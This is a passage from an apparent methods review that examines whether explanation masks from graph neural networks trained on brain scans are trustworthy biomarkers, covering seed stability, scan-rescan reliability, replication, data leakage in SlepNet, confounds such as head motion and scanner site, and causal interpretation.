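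Even so, redundancy is likely to matter at least as much in resting scans, where neighbouring regions are also strongly correlated. A poor match with the literature is therefore not good evidence that a mask is unfaithful. A mask that highlights a ventricle may also be faithful, if the network relies on an artefact.

A good match between the highlighted regions and published findings is also not strong evidence that the model relies on those regions. It can be some evidence when the network is accurate and only one part of the brain contains the relevant information. Telling hand movements from tongue movements comes close to this, because an accurate network must be using movement-related activity somewhere. Psychiatric diagnoses are very different, because the published findings cover much of the brain and many combinations of regions could support the same modest accuracy.

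The results of Thomas and colleagues suggest that researchers who try several explanation methods and publish the map that best fits earlier studies will tend to pick a less faithful map. Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLift SHAP for understanding a network's decisions, and gradient methods for studying the link between brain activity and mental states. In the second case, they also insist on comparing the map with a standard analysis of the same data.

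A direct test of the OCD mask would need only the trained SlepNet and the 51 people's scans. Researchers could replace the signals in the parietal, dorsolateral prefrontal and left temporal clusters with their averages across people, do the same for an equal number of other clusters of similar size, and compare how much the predicted probabilities change. Probabilities would be more useful than accuracy because, with so few people, a real effect might not change any predicted diagnosis.

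## Repeated training, repeated scans and new samples

A deletion test can show that one trained network relies on a region, but not whether a second training run, a second scan or a second group of people would lead to the same region. A biomarker should stay the same across all three, since changing the starting weights or recruiting different patients does not change the illness. Repeated training is the easiest to check because it needs no new data.

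### New random seeds

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. To compare the regions that two seeds highlight, researchers often use the Jaccard index, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items on them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one run's top five regions are the precuneus, thalamus, insula, amygdala and putamen, and another's are the precuneus, thalamus, insula, caudate and hippocampus. The lists contain seven different regions and share three of them, so their Jaccard index is 3/7, or 0.43. Two top-20 lists that share 17 regions have an index of 17/23, or 0.74. Two top-20 lists picked at random from 116 regions would share three or four on average, for an index of about 0.09.

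In *Learning Multi-Scale Hypergraph for High-Order Brain Connectivity Analysis*, Sim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared the top 20 regions across training runs of MuHL, a network that sorts regions into overlapping groups called hyperedges. They used data from 650 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) and 181 in a study of Parkinson's disease.

| Training runs compared | Jaccard index, Alzheimer's data (160 regions) | Jaccard index, Parkinson's data (116 regions) |
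|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.893 | 0.824 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.770 |
| 20 | 0.835 | 0.746 |
| 30 | 0.817 | 0.735 |

If these values are averages over pairs of runs, two runs typically share 17 to 19 of their top 20 regions, far more than expected by chance. But adding runs should not systematically change such an average, so the index's continued fall is odd. The first few runs may have agreed unusually well, or the index may compare all the lists at once, in which case any two runs agree even better than the values in the table indicate.

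It is less clear what these stable scores measure. For the Alzheimer's data, MuHL divides each region's membership among 16 hyperedges, or groups of regions, in shares that add up to 1. It then keeps the region's three largest shares and sets the rest to zero. Sim and colleagues add up the remaining shares to get the region's importance. Going by the printed formulas, a region scores close to 1 if it belongs almost entirely to three groups or fewer, and 3/16 if it belongs equally to all 16. The score describes how distinctive the region's data are, which may have little to do with the diagnosis.

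The Alzheimer's results fit this reading. Eight of the top ten regions lie below the cortex, although only 12 of the 160 regions do. One of the four measurements that the network receives for each region is the thickness of the cortex, which these deep structures don't have. Whatever number fills the gap would set them apart in healthy people and patients alike, and every training run would find them again. (The hippocampus is among the eight, and it does shrink in Alzheimer's disease, so the list is not necessarily wrong.)

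The classifier was much less stable than its list of regions. It sorted people into five groups, from healthy to Alzheimer's disease, with 93.2% accuracy when Sim and colleagues trained and tested it on the pooled ADNI data. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when they trained it on one phase of ADNI and tested it on the others. Agreement between seeds did not predict this drop. Sim and colleagues caution against treating the regions as causal biomarkers.

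Other graph networks can be far less consistent. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) trained four types of network on 13 graphs unrelated to the brain, such as citation networks and linked web pages. They used five seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the split between training and test data, and compared the 20 most important input features for each class. The average Jaccard index ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. The two extremes came from different types of network trained on the same graph of Wikipedia pages about squirrels.

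The perfect score shows why repeatability is not enough. When that network received only the 20 features it highlighted every time, its accuracy was 20%, the same as guessing among the five classes. Sahoo and Mishra point out that listing the most frequent features of each class also gives an index of 1.00, because the list does not depend on what the network has learned.

A fixed rule for choosing examples can also hide instability. *GRAFT* explains a class by averaging over ten example nodes, and its rule always picks the same ten from a given trained network. When Sahoo and Mishra picked the examples at random instead, the index for the same network fell from 1.00 to between 0.12 and 0.43, depending on the graph. Similarly, a brain study that always averaged a mask over the same patients would produce a reproducible picture, but another selection of patients might produce a different one.

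SlepNet's ten training runs on each OCD dataset already provide most of what a seed test needs, since they give 45 pairs of masks to compare. If Viswanath and colleagues took the ten brightest of the 60 clusters in each run, random masks would have an average Jaccard index of about 0.09. They don't report whether the runs agreed.

### The same people scanned again

A map used to guide one person's treatment has to stay roughly the same between scans unless that person's condition changes.

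Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, tested this with ADNI. Their model was an ordinary neural network, not a GNN, and it predicted scores on two cognitive tests from the 19,900 connections between 200 regions. To explain a prediction, they grouped the regions into seven functional networks, set all the connections of one network to zero, and recorded how much the predicted score changed. Repeating this for each functional network gives seven numbers per scan. They then compared the order of these numbers between scans using Spearman's rank correlation, which for seven items is

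ρ = 1 − Σd² / 56,

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If two neighbours in the ranking swap places, ρ is 0.96. If the top network drops to fifth place, the four below it move up one, and the last two swap places, ρ is 0.61.

| Comparison | Rank correlation, first test | Rank correlation, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the same scan (132 people) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two visits by the same person (74 people, 205 pairs of scans) | 0.61 | 0.62 |
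| Visits by two different people | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The first row overstates repeatability because the two halves were made up of alternate images from one scan and so covered the same minutes. The researchers also filtered the signals to keep only fluctuations that take ten seconds or longer. In many scans the images are only a few seconds apart, so neighbouring images contain nearly the same information. Comparing the first half of a scan with the second would be a harder test.

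The last row matters most for claims about individuals. Bhat and colleagues calculated it by pairing each person's first scan with somebody else's later scans, and repeated this for 10,000 random pairings. The correlation of 0.61 alone overstates how personal the maps are, because a stranger's map already gives 0.46. Using the same person's map adds only 0.15, or about 27% of the distance from 0.46 to perfect agreement. This difference is real, because none of the random pairings matched the correlation for the correct pairs, but it is small for a map that is supposed to show what is going on in one person's brain.

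Part of the shared pattern comes from the method. Deleting either of two functional networks also removes the connections between them, which links their scores in everyone. The number of deleted connections does not seem to explain the shared pattern, since larger networks did not score higher. The model was weak, explaining about 5% of the variation in one test and 9% in the other. Bhat and colleagues suggest that it may respond mainly to features that the whole group shares. A better model might produce maps that differ more from person to person.

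The fall from 0.95 to 0.61 may partly reflect real changes in the participants' brains as well as measurement error. The median gap between visits was two years, most participants were in their sixties to eighties, and some had dementia or milder cognitive problems. They were not psychiatric patients, and how stable a map should be depends on the condition. Autism is lifelong, so a map of it should change little over two years, but depression comes and goes, so a map that changes after recovery might be correct. Scanning people twice within a few days would better separate measurement error from real change.

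Single connections are even less reliable than these seven-network summaries. Bhat and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a mean intraclass correlation of 0.29, which means that only 29% of the variation in a typical connection reflects lasting differences between people. Random measurement noise of this size shrinks a group difference, measured in standard deviations, to √0.29 = 0.54 of its true size. If the connection with the largest difference in the OCD mega-analysis (0.27 standard deviations) was about this reliable, the difference would be 0.50 without the noise. The noise also changes how the connections rank, which is a problem for a mask because the top connections in a small study may rank highly by chance.

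### The same method on new people

Applying one method to two groups of patients removes a major source of disagreement between published studies, which usually differ in their networks as well as their participants. The review by Chan and colleagues contains several such pairs. One comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A-GCL*, who applied a trainable mask to 987 people from the first release of ABIDE and 532 from the second. The review lists six top regions for each:

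- **First release:** right middle temporal gyrus, left middle occipital gyrus, right precuneus, left middle temporal gyrus, left fusiform gyrus, right lingual gyrus.
- **Second release:** right middle temporal gyrus, left middle occipital gyrus, right precuneus, right superior temporal gyrus, right superior frontal gyrus, left cerebellum.

The first three regions are the same. If each list were a random choice of six regions out of N, the probability of sharing at least three would be

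P = Σ C(6, m) C(N − 6, 6 − m) / C(N, 6),

summed over m from 3 to 6. This gives 0.3% for the 90-region version of the AAL atlas and 0.15% for the 116-region version. The review says that the atlas had 90 regions, but that version leaves out the cerebellum, which appears on the second list, so 116 may be closer. Either way, luck is a poor explanation.

It is still unclear whether the mask highlighted features of autism or features common to all brains. Suppose the method tends to highlight the same 20 regions in any group of people, perhaps because those regions have strong or well-connected signals. If two sets of six regions were drawn at random from those 20, they would share at least three regions 23% of the time. With a pool of 30 regions, this would happen 8% of the time.

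The way the mask learns makes this a serious possibility. A small network calculates the probability of keeping each connection, and the program drops connections at random according to these probabilities. Training teaches a second network to give similar descriptions to a person's full and reduced graphs, and different descriptions to other people's graphs. The diagnosis comes in only after this training, when a simple classifier sorts the finished descriptions. If the region lists come from the mask alone, they show which connections help to describe a brain, and autistic people may not differ from controls in those connections.

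The review also lists the three regions that the mask highlighted in data on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder: the right precentral gyrus, the right thalamus and the right middle frontal gyrus. None of these is among the nine regions on the two autism lists, which is some evidence against a universal pattern. It is only mild evidence for a pattern specific to autism, because this would happen about 14% of the time if all the lists were random choices from the same 20 regions. Running the mask on controls alone would be more decisive. If the right precuneus still ranked highest, its appearance on both autism lists would not be evidence about autism.

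*BLEG* has a similar problem because it ranks regions by averaging the network's internal representation of each region over all participants, without comparing patients with controls. The precuneus and the anterior cingulate are among its top ten regions in both ABIDE and a second dataset, ZDXX.

Two more pairs in the review overlap even more than the autism lists do:

| Method | Samples | Items listed | Shared | Probability if chosen at random |
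|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask of Zhang and colleagues, autism | ABIDE, first and second release | 6 and 6 regions | 3 | 0.15% to 0.3% |
| Pooling network of Zhu and colleagues, schizophrenia | Two American samples (112 and 80 people) | 6 and 5 regions | 4 | 0.003% |
| Attention network of Kong and colleagues, depression | Two Chinese samples (520 and 667 people) | 8 and 9 connections | 3 | Less than 0.001% |

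The depression result is less impressive than its tiny probability suggests. Most of the listed connections, six in one sample and seven in the other, join matching regions of the left and right hemispheres. The atlas has only 45 such pairs, so if six and seven were picked from them at random, the two lists would share at least two pairs 23% of the time. The actual lists share two, the left and right caudate and the left and right superior occipital gyrus. The third shared connection joins two neighbouring parts of the left inferior frontal gyrus. Kong and colleagues also applied their network to ABIDE, where the same connection is on the list for autism, so it probably reflects something about brains in general or the network rather than depression.

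The schizophrenia overlap is harder to explain by chance. All 11 entries are in the left hemisphere, but even if regions were drawn at random from only the 45 on that side, an overlap of four would have a probability of about 0.05%. The review has no list from the same network for healthy people or another disorder, so here too the overlap could reflect a brain-wide pattern shared with those groups.

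Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder*, tested a finding more broadly, in 1,249 people with depression and 1,249 controls from REST-meta-MDD and a second, mostly European collection. According to Chan and colleagues, the connection between the left and right thalamus was stronger in people with depression across most datasets and explanation methods. This is more informative than a region that is repeatedly highlighted, because it specifies a direction, which another study could contradict. Matching left and right regions are usually strongly correlated, which might explain why a network highlights this connection, but not why it would be stronger in patients.

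The network's accuracy was only 61.3%, and a support vector machine reached 61.2%. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, 61.3% corresponds to a difference of 0.57 standard deviations between patients and controls. That difference is based on the whole brain, so a single connection probably differs by much less. The connection could still be a real feature of depression, and comparing it directly between patients and controls in each collection would test this without a GNN.

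Repetition is much better at ruling out noise than artefacts. If a real marker would reappear in 80% of new samples and a region highlighted by noise in 5%, one successful repeat multiplies the odds of a real marker over noise by 16, and one failure cuts them to about a fifth. But if patients move more than controls at every hospital, the effects of movement will also reappear 80% of the time, and a successful repeat will leave the odds of a real marker over an artefact unchanged.

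Some researchers look for explanations that hold across sites. Chan and colleagues mention earlier work that used integrated gradients to separate site-specific biomarkers of schizophrenia from those common to all sites. This can filter out artefacts specific to one scanner, but not those that the sites share. And if training rewards a network for giving the same explanation at every site, agreement between those sites is no longer independent evidence. Researchers would then need to check the explanation at a site left out of training.

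### Many answers that predict equally well

A mask can also fail to repeat even when every version of it is faithful. The three methods by Zheng and colleagues that highlighted entirely different connections in depression had accuracies of 70%, 72% and 73% on the same 1,604 scans. On ABIDE, their accuracies were 70.2% to 71.0%, and again no connection appeared on more than one list. These accuracies are too close to justify preferring any one list.

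A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose patients and controls differ by d standard deviations on each of m independent connections. The best classifier that uses all m of them has an accuracy of

Φ(d√m / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 200 connections each differ by 0.2 standard deviations, any 50 of them give an accuracy of 76%, about the average for the autism studies in the review. Four networks could each use a different 50, predict equally well, and have no connection in common. All four masks would be faithful, and all four would highlight real differences, but each would miss three quarters of them.

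(Using all 200 connections would raise the accuracy to 92% in this model. In real brains the connections are correlated, and a network has to learn their weights from limited data, so the gain from adding more of them fades much sooner.)

Agreement between seeds can therefore give false confidence. A network's design may lead every training run to highlight the same 50 connections, while another design would highlight a different set. Sahoo and Mishra measured agreement between designs as the share of the top 20 features that at least three of their four network types had in common. It was 53% on one graph of university web pages but only 4% on the squirrel pages, where one network type had shown perfect agreement between seeds.

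To estimate how many different sets of connections can predict a diagnosis, researchers could remove the highlighted connections, train a new network on the rest, and repeat until accuracy falls to chance. If the first set is much more predictive than the others, accuracy should drop sharply after the first round. The autism network of Hu and colleagues was still above chance after losing 17% of its features without retraining, which suggests that several rounds would be possible. If a fifth set predicted autism as well as the first, there would be no reason to publish only the first as the biomarker.

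## Data leakage and confounding

A mask can faithfully show which brain regions a classifier uses and still mislead about the disorder if the classifier has learned the wrong thing. This can happen through data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training or model selection and raises the reported accuracy above what the model would achieve on new people. Another possible cause is a confound, a factor such as head motion or medication that differs between patients and controls and can drive the prediction. Testing on new people exposes leakage, but not a confound that the new patients share.

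### Who was in SlepNet's test set

Viswanath and colleagues made a separate graph from each of the 420 images in each person's scan, which produced 21,420 graphs from 51 people. In each of ten runs, they used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They describe the task as "subject-level classification" but do not say whether they split the data by person or by graph.

A random split of the graphs would put about 336 of each person's graphs in the training set and 84 in the test set. The network could then score well by identifying the person and outputting the diagnosis attached to that person in training. Because fMRI signals change slowly, it might only need to match each test graph to a similar one from the same scan. About 96% of test graphs would have the graph immediately before or after them in the training set.

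On the first OCD dataset, three of the comparison networks had the same accuracy (55.01%) and the same standard deviation across runs (0.80 percentage points). Three different designs are very unlikely to match to two decimals on both numbers unless they make the same predictions. The simplest explanation is that all three classified everyone as a control, which is correct for 28 of the 51 people, or 54.9%.

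The accuracy of a constant answer is just the share of controls in the test set. If n items are drawn at random from N, and a proportion p of them are controls, that share has a standard deviation of

√[p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)].

| What the split divides | Size of test set | Expected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 people | 14.2 points |
| Graphs | 4,284 graphs | 0.7 points |

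The reported standard deviation of 0.80 points fits a split by graph and is far too small for a random split by person. This suggests that the same people were in both the training and test sets. That is an inference from the published numbers, but the obvious alternatives fit worse. If every run had used the same test people, or the same balance of patients and controls, the score for a constant answer would not have varied at all. If 0.80 were a standard error instead, a split by person would still have given about 4.5.

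The autism data show the same pattern. With 40 autistic people and 40 controls, if people were split at random, the accuracy of a model that always gave the same answer would vary by about 11 points. The same three networks scored 51.1% to 51.2%, with standard deviations of about 0.7 points.

This explanation fits the second OCD dataset less well. The three networks again have the same mean accuracy, 57.65% with a standard deviation of 0.85, but always answering "control" should give 54.9% there too. Controls would make up a larger share of the graphs if some patients' scans were shorter or incomplete, but the paper lists 420 images for this dataset as well. The small standard deviation still suggests that the data were split by graph, but the mean remains unexplained. Viswanath and colleagues give an address for their code, and the line that divides the data would show whether they split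 it by graph.

Viswanath and colleagues openly describe a second leak. They trained the model for 300 passes through the data and recorded the results from the pass with the highest test accuracy. They also tuned the training settings but don't say which data they used to compare them.

The effect of choosing the best pass depends on how the data were split. With 4,284 test graphs, an accuracy of 85% would vary by chance by only about half a point, so choosing the best pass would add little, but with ten test people it could add a lot. The ENIGMA-OCD result for unmedicated patients was equivalent to an accuracy of about 58%. If a classifier with that accuracy had 20 independent attempts at classifying the same ten people, its best attempt would average about 85%, almost exactly SlepNet's accuracy on the first dataset. But SlepNet's results had a standard deviation of only 0.46 points, and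 results from ten people at a time would vary much more, so the more likely explanation is the same people being in both the training and test sets.

### How a mask can highlight individuals

Suppose that region A has a typical signal level in each of four people:

| Person | Typical level in region A |
|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 5 |
| Patient 2 | 1 |
| Control 1 | 4 |
| Control 2 | 2 |

The average level in region A is 3 for both patients and controls. A network trained on images of these four people can still learn that levels near 5 or 1 mean "patient" and levels near 4 or 2 mean "control". It will classify new images of the same people perfectly but be useless for a fifth person. A faithful mask will highlight region A, and a deletion test will confirm that the network relies on it.

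Brain-graph networks can memorise the people they are trained on. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a graph attention network to tell autistic people from controls, using half of 871 people from ABIDE. The network was 30.5 percentage points more accurate on that half than on the other. Using only its output probabilities, they could tell training participants from new people with an AUC of 0.710, higher than the network's own AUC of 0.610 for telling autistic people from controls.

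If SlepNet did something similar, its mask would favour regions that vary from person to person. The frontal and parietal association areas are among the brain regions whose connectivity varies most between people, and two of the three areas that Viswanath and colleagues name are the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe. This overlap is suggestive at most, because SlepNet classifies single images, not connectivity.

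Other results in the paper are hard to interpret. Accuracy on the first OCD dataset rose from 64.0% with five Slepian functions to 84.7% with 100 and 92.9% with 500. Finer spatial detail would help a network recognise individuals, but it could also contain more information about OCD. Viswanath and colleagues also used SlepNet's learned representations to predict people's sex, with only 58.2% accuracy. If the representations clearly identified each person, and this test also split each person's data across the two sets, sex should have been easy to predict. But training a network on diagnoses does not require it to keep two patients distinguishable from each other.

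The best test would be to retrain SlepNet with all of each person's graphs on the same side of the split. Researchers could also repeat the original procedure with the diagnoses shuffled among the 51 people. An accuracy near 85% would then show that SlepNet was recognising individuals. If the mask also highlighted the same areas, there would be little reason to connect those areas with OCD.

### How much leakage changes

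*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of leakage by introducing it on purpose. The study used linear models to predict age, attention problems and scores on a visual reasoning test from functional connectivity in four large datasets. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values in one dataset, which had 424 to 605 young people depending on the measure.

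| Procedure | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Test people included when selecting connections | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 20% of people duplicated | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

Leakage did the most harm where the real signal was weakest. The model could not predict attention problems, yet using the whole dataset to select connections made it look moderately successful. Psychiatric diagnoses also have weak signals, and leaky selection may explain the 98.2% accuracy of the autism network that Vidya and colleagues trained. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a study with 254 citations that appeared to predict suicidal thoughts in young people. Its model had no predictive power once other researchers removed the leak from its feature selection, and the article has been retracted.

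Some leaks had little effect. Putting members of the same family in both the training and test sets changed the correlations by at most 0.02 in the full datasets, and by up to 0.04 in a sample consisting only of twins. The effects varied more in small samples. In one dataset, the family leak changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and 0.25 in samples of 100 people, compared with between −0.12 and 0.13 in samples of 400.

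Rosenblatt and colleagues also compared the models' coefficients, which are the closest thing a linear model has to a mask. With leaky feature selection, the coefficients had a median correlation of only 0.39 to 0.72 with those of the clean model, depending on the dataset and the trait. With duplicated people, the median correlation was 0.74 to 0.93. Duplication distorted the coefficients less than it inflated the accuracy, but only a fifth of the people were duplicated. If SlepNet's graphs were split at random, nearly everyone was in both the training and test sets. Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to be more susceptible to leakage than their own models because networks can memorise data.

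A single pipeline can also contain several leaks. Ubaida and colleagues audited an autism classifier with a reported accuracy of 0.999 and found five leaks. Most of the inflation came from two questionnaire datasets in which the "diagnosis" was a cut-off on the sum of the answers. The classifier received those answers, so it could reproduce the diagnosis by adding them up. Removing the questionnaires lowered the balanced accuracy, which gives patients and controls equal weight, to 0.637. With all the leaks closed, the best system reached 0.632. Like SlepNet, the original pipeline had kept the version of the network that did best on the test data. Without this selection, the network assigned almost everyone to the same class.

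### Head motion

When a person moves, the signals of many regions change at once. Suppose two regions each have a signal with a variance of 1 and a true correlation of ρ, and movement adds the same noise, with variance v, to both. The measured correlation becomes

(ρ + v) / (1 + v).

Suppose the true correlation ρ between two regions is 0.30 in everybody, but the variance v of the noise they share from movement, relative to the signal variance, is 0.1 in controls and 0.2 in patients. The measured correlations are then 0.36 and 0.42. A mask could highlight the connection, and researchers could report that it is stronger in patients, although the brains do not differ. Neighbouring regions share more of this noise than distant ones, so movement tends to produce a pattern of strong short connections and weak long ones, which is easy to mistake for the disorder reorganising the brain.

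Researchers usually correct for motion in several steps. Rosenblatt and colleagues excluded scans with an average movement of more than 0.2 mm between images. They also removed the part of each signal that they could predict from 24 motion measurements: the head's position and rotation along three axes, the rates of change of these six numbers, and the squares of all twelve. This removes effects proportional to those measurements, but leaves more complicated effects and the effects of movements too brief for the scanner to register.

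Stricter motion correction has a drawback when movement is part of the condition. Restlessness is a symptom of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, so excluding everyone who moves leaves a sample of unusually still patients. Adjusting for motion can also remove real brain differences that accompany restlessness.

### Scanner site

According to Ubaida and colleagues, the site where a person was scanned accounts for most of the variance in ABIDE's connectivity values. Site also predicts diagnosis, because the sites recruited different proportions of autistic people. In their sample, 43 of 67 people at one site were autistic, compared with 8 of 27 at another. A model that always answered "control" would be right for 53.7% of the 871 people. A model that identified each person's site and chose the more common group there would be right for 57.6%, without using any features of autism.

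A network that used the scanning site to predict autism would rely on regions where scanners differ. These include the underside of the frontal lobe and the tips of the temporal lobes, where the signal is easily degraded, and the bottom of the cerebellum, which some sites leave out of the scan. If these regions were highlighted, readers could mistake them for findings about autism.

The usual correction rescales each connection within each site:

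c̃ = (c − μₛ)/σₛ + μ,

where μₛ and σₛ are the connection's mean and standard deviation at site s, and μ is its overall mean. Afterwards every site has the same average for every connection. But if the sites have different proportions of patients, the correction also removes part of the illness. Suppose a connection is 0.20 weaker in autistic people everywhere. At a site where 64% of people are autistic, the site's mean is 0.128 below the controls' value, so after subtracting the mean an autistic person has −0.072. At a site where 30% are autistic, an identical person has −0.14.

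Matching average connection strengths across sites leaves site differences in how connections vary together, which a neural network can detect. If a study used one scanner for all the patients and another for all the controls, no correction could separate the effects of the scanner from those of the disorder.

Testing on a site excluded from training prevents a network from gaining accuracy by memorising each site's mix of diagnoses. Ubaida and colleagues held out each of their 17 sites in turn. Their graph attention network had an AUC of 0.648 overall and did worse than chance at two sites. Many studies include the test site's scans when fitting the correction for site differences. Doing so raised the AUC of some models by 0.02 to 0.03 but did not raise the graph network's. Rosenblatt and colleagues, whose datasets had healthier participants and were better harmonised, found that fitting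 the correction on all participants made almost no difference.

### Medication

Medication is harder to correct for because controls rarely take psychiatric drugs. Researchers can therefore estimate the drugs' effect only by comparing medicated with unmedicated patients, who usually differ in other ways, such as how ill they are. Subtracting this estimate from the data may so remove part of the illness's effect, or leave part of the drugs' effect behind.

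Antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors, which are concentrated in the striatum, and leading theories of schizophrenia also involve dopamine in the striatum. If a mask from medicated patients highlights the striatum, it can look convincing because it matches the literature, whether the network has detected the illness or the treatment. In the structural scans of OCD patients, medication was easier to detect than the illness.

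Scanning only unmedicated patients, as in both SlepNet datasets, avoids the immediate effects of drugs, but earlier treatment may have had lasting effects. Unmedicated patients may also be less ill than other patients, or may have stopped taking medication because it did not help them. A mask from such a sample might not apply to patients in general.

### Age and sex

The brain contains much more information about age and sex than about most psychiatric diagnoses. In the experiments by Rosenblatt and colleagues, connectivity accounted for about 64% of the variation in age in a sample of young people (a correlation of 0.80). *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis* reports an AUC of about 0.83 for predicting sex in one dataset, and no more than 0.74 for predicting autism in another.

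Even a modest imbalance between patients and controls can therefore help a classifier. If 80% of patients and 60% of controls are male, and the groups are the same size, a network that detects sex perfectly and labels every male a patient and every female a control will be right 60% of the time. Its mask will show regions that differ between the sexes.

Viswanath and colleagues describe the controls in their second OCD dataset as matched to the patients for age, gender and IQ, which removes the simplest version of this problem. But matching averages is not always enough, because a group of 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds can have the same mean age as a group of 40-year-olds, and a network could easily distinguish the two groups.

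Ubaida and colleagues measured how far such background information goes in ABIDE. A model that never saw a brain scan, and used only age, sex, IQ, handedness, head motion and whether people's eyes were open, had an AUC of 0.615. That is not far below the 0.648 of the graph attention network. The comparison does not show that the graph network used the same information, but it does show that an AUC in this range can arise without any brain data. (IQ is a debatable item on the list, since a difference in IQ may be part of how autism affects some people.)

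Adjusting for background variables can substantially change which connections a model highlights while barely changing its accuracy. When Rosenblatt and colleagues left out the adjustment, the correlation between predicted and actual values typically rose by about 0.05 or less, but the model's coefficients had a median correlation of only 0.31 to 0.84 with those of the adjusted model. The adjustment must be fitted on the training data alone, because fitting it on everyone lowered the correlation between predicted and actual values by up to 0.09. It can also leak information, because subtracting a multiple of each person's age from every connection adds information about age to the data, and a flexible network may be able to recover it.

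### How well scans separate patients from controls

*A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2024) is the largest systematic search for biomarkers of depression so far. It used several kinds of brain imaging and genetic data from 1,801 patients and controls. Winter and colleagues trained more than 2.4 million models, whose accuracies ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%. Combining several types of scan did not help much. They concluded that none of the models was a biomarker that could identify individual patients, although models that combined many measurements did better than single measurements.

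The 62.0% accuracy is probably not just luck. If 2.4 million models had each guessed at random for all 1,801 people, with the groups equal in size, the best would have scored about 56%. So the scans probably contain some information that distinguishes the groups, whether it comes from depression or from a confound.

Results for autism are a little better. Ubaida and colleagues cite a blind competition in which the best entries had an AUC of about 0.80 on hidden data and 0.72 on data from another site. In their own strictest test, they held out three large sites with 359 people until the end. On those sites, a support vector machine reached 0.738 and the graph attention network 0.706.

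Graph networks do not seem to outperform simpler models. In the main test by Ubaida and colleagues, the support vector machine had an AUC of 0.679, compared with 0.675 for a network modelled on BrainGNN and 0.648 for the graph attention network. The gap between 0.679 and 0.648 could be due to chance, but the support vector machine did better at 13 of the 17 sites, even though it received only the strongest 23% of the connections and the graph attention network received all of them.

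*Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis* compared graph networks with classical models on four datasets and found that logistic regression and similar methods did as well as the best graph networks and better than most. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of edges. With no edges, each region keeps its own data and message passing does nothing. Most of the graph networks lost accuracy as edges were added. Those whose accuracy stayed stable had shortcuts that carry the original data past the message passing, and their accuracy fell too when the researchers removed the shortcuts.

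The likely reason is that each region's row of correlations already describes its relation to the whole brain, so the rows contain much of the same information. In ABIDE, the 200 numbers per region varied along only about 26 independent dimensions. Averaging such similar rows makes the regions even more alike, which blurs the differences a classifier needs and would also blur a region-by-region explanation.

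Chan and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that basic graph networks do no better than other neural networks, but cite more specialised designs that brought significant improvements. Those improvements would be more convincing if the comparisons included a well-tuned linear model and data from a site not used in training. SlepNet's comparison included neither. Viswanath and colleagues compared it only with other graph-based methods, three of which seem to have given the same answer every time.

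### What low accuracy means for a mask

If the scores of patients and controls follow bell curves of equal width, and the groups are the same size, the curves overlap by 2 × (1 − accuracy). An accuracy of 62% therefore means an overlap of 76%. A mask from such a model describes a group tendency. If it were used to explain individual patients' diagnoses, it would be explaining a wrong prediction in 38 cases out of 100.

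Low accuracy also makes confounds harder to exclude, because a smaller confound could then account for everything the mask highlights. A moderate imbalance in age or sex could produce an accuracy of 60%, but in well-matched groups no plausible difference in either could produce 95% without data leakage.

A weak classifier can still be informative about groups. With thousands of people, researchers can measure small differences precisely, and a region may matter to a disorder even if it is little help in predicting any one person's diagnosis. A mask from a network with an AUC of 0.65 at sites excluded from training may deserve more attention than one from a network with 95% accuracy on people in its training data.

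Researchers could check such a mask by training the same network on the same scans to predict head motion, site, age and sex instead of the diagnosis, then comparing the resulting masks. If the autism mask closely resembled the head-motion mask, they would have good reason not to call it a map of autism. A clear difference would be reassuring, but it would not rule out unrecorded confounds such as sleep, caffeine or past medication.

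## From predictive region to disease mechanism

Suppose SlepNet's OCD mask passed every check so far: the network relies on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the mask selects that region again in new training runs and new patients, and the region is not just cancelling noise or reflecting head motion. The region could still play no part in producing obsessions or compulsions.

### Five causal stories about one region

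At least five explanations fit such a result, and they lead to different predictions about people scanned before becoming ill and about treatments that return the region to normal.

| Story | What happens | Visible before onset? | Effect of normalising the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Weak prefrontal control lets intrusive thoughts persist, and rituals follow | Yes | Symptoms improve |
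| Consequence | OCD starts elsewhere, and years of rituals change the prefrontal cortex | No | None |
| Compensation | OCD starts elsewhere, and the prefrontal cortex works harder to resist it | No | Symptoms may get worse |
| Treatment | Medication or therapy changes the region | No | None |
| Shared cause | A gene variant alters the prefrontal cortex and, separately, the striatum, which produces the symptoms | Probably | None |

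SlepNet's patients were unmedicated, so treatment is a less likely explanation for their brain differences. In the study by Yang and colleagues, unaffected siblings also had a prefrontal difference. This fits well with a shared cause behind both the brain difference and the illness, but it also fits a mechanism in which the brain difference leads to illness only when a second factor is present.

A classifier cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people have OCD, and the region is abnormal in 60% of them and 30% of everyone else. Then 3,060 people have an abnormal region and 3.9% of them have OCD, compared with 1.2% of the other 6,940. If the region causes the illness and nothing else distorts the comparison, normalising it in everybody would leave about 115 cases of OCD instead of 200. If the illness changes the region, normalising it would leave all 200. The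 scans and diagnoses are the same either way, so a network trained on them would learn the same mask.

### What CI-GNN estimates

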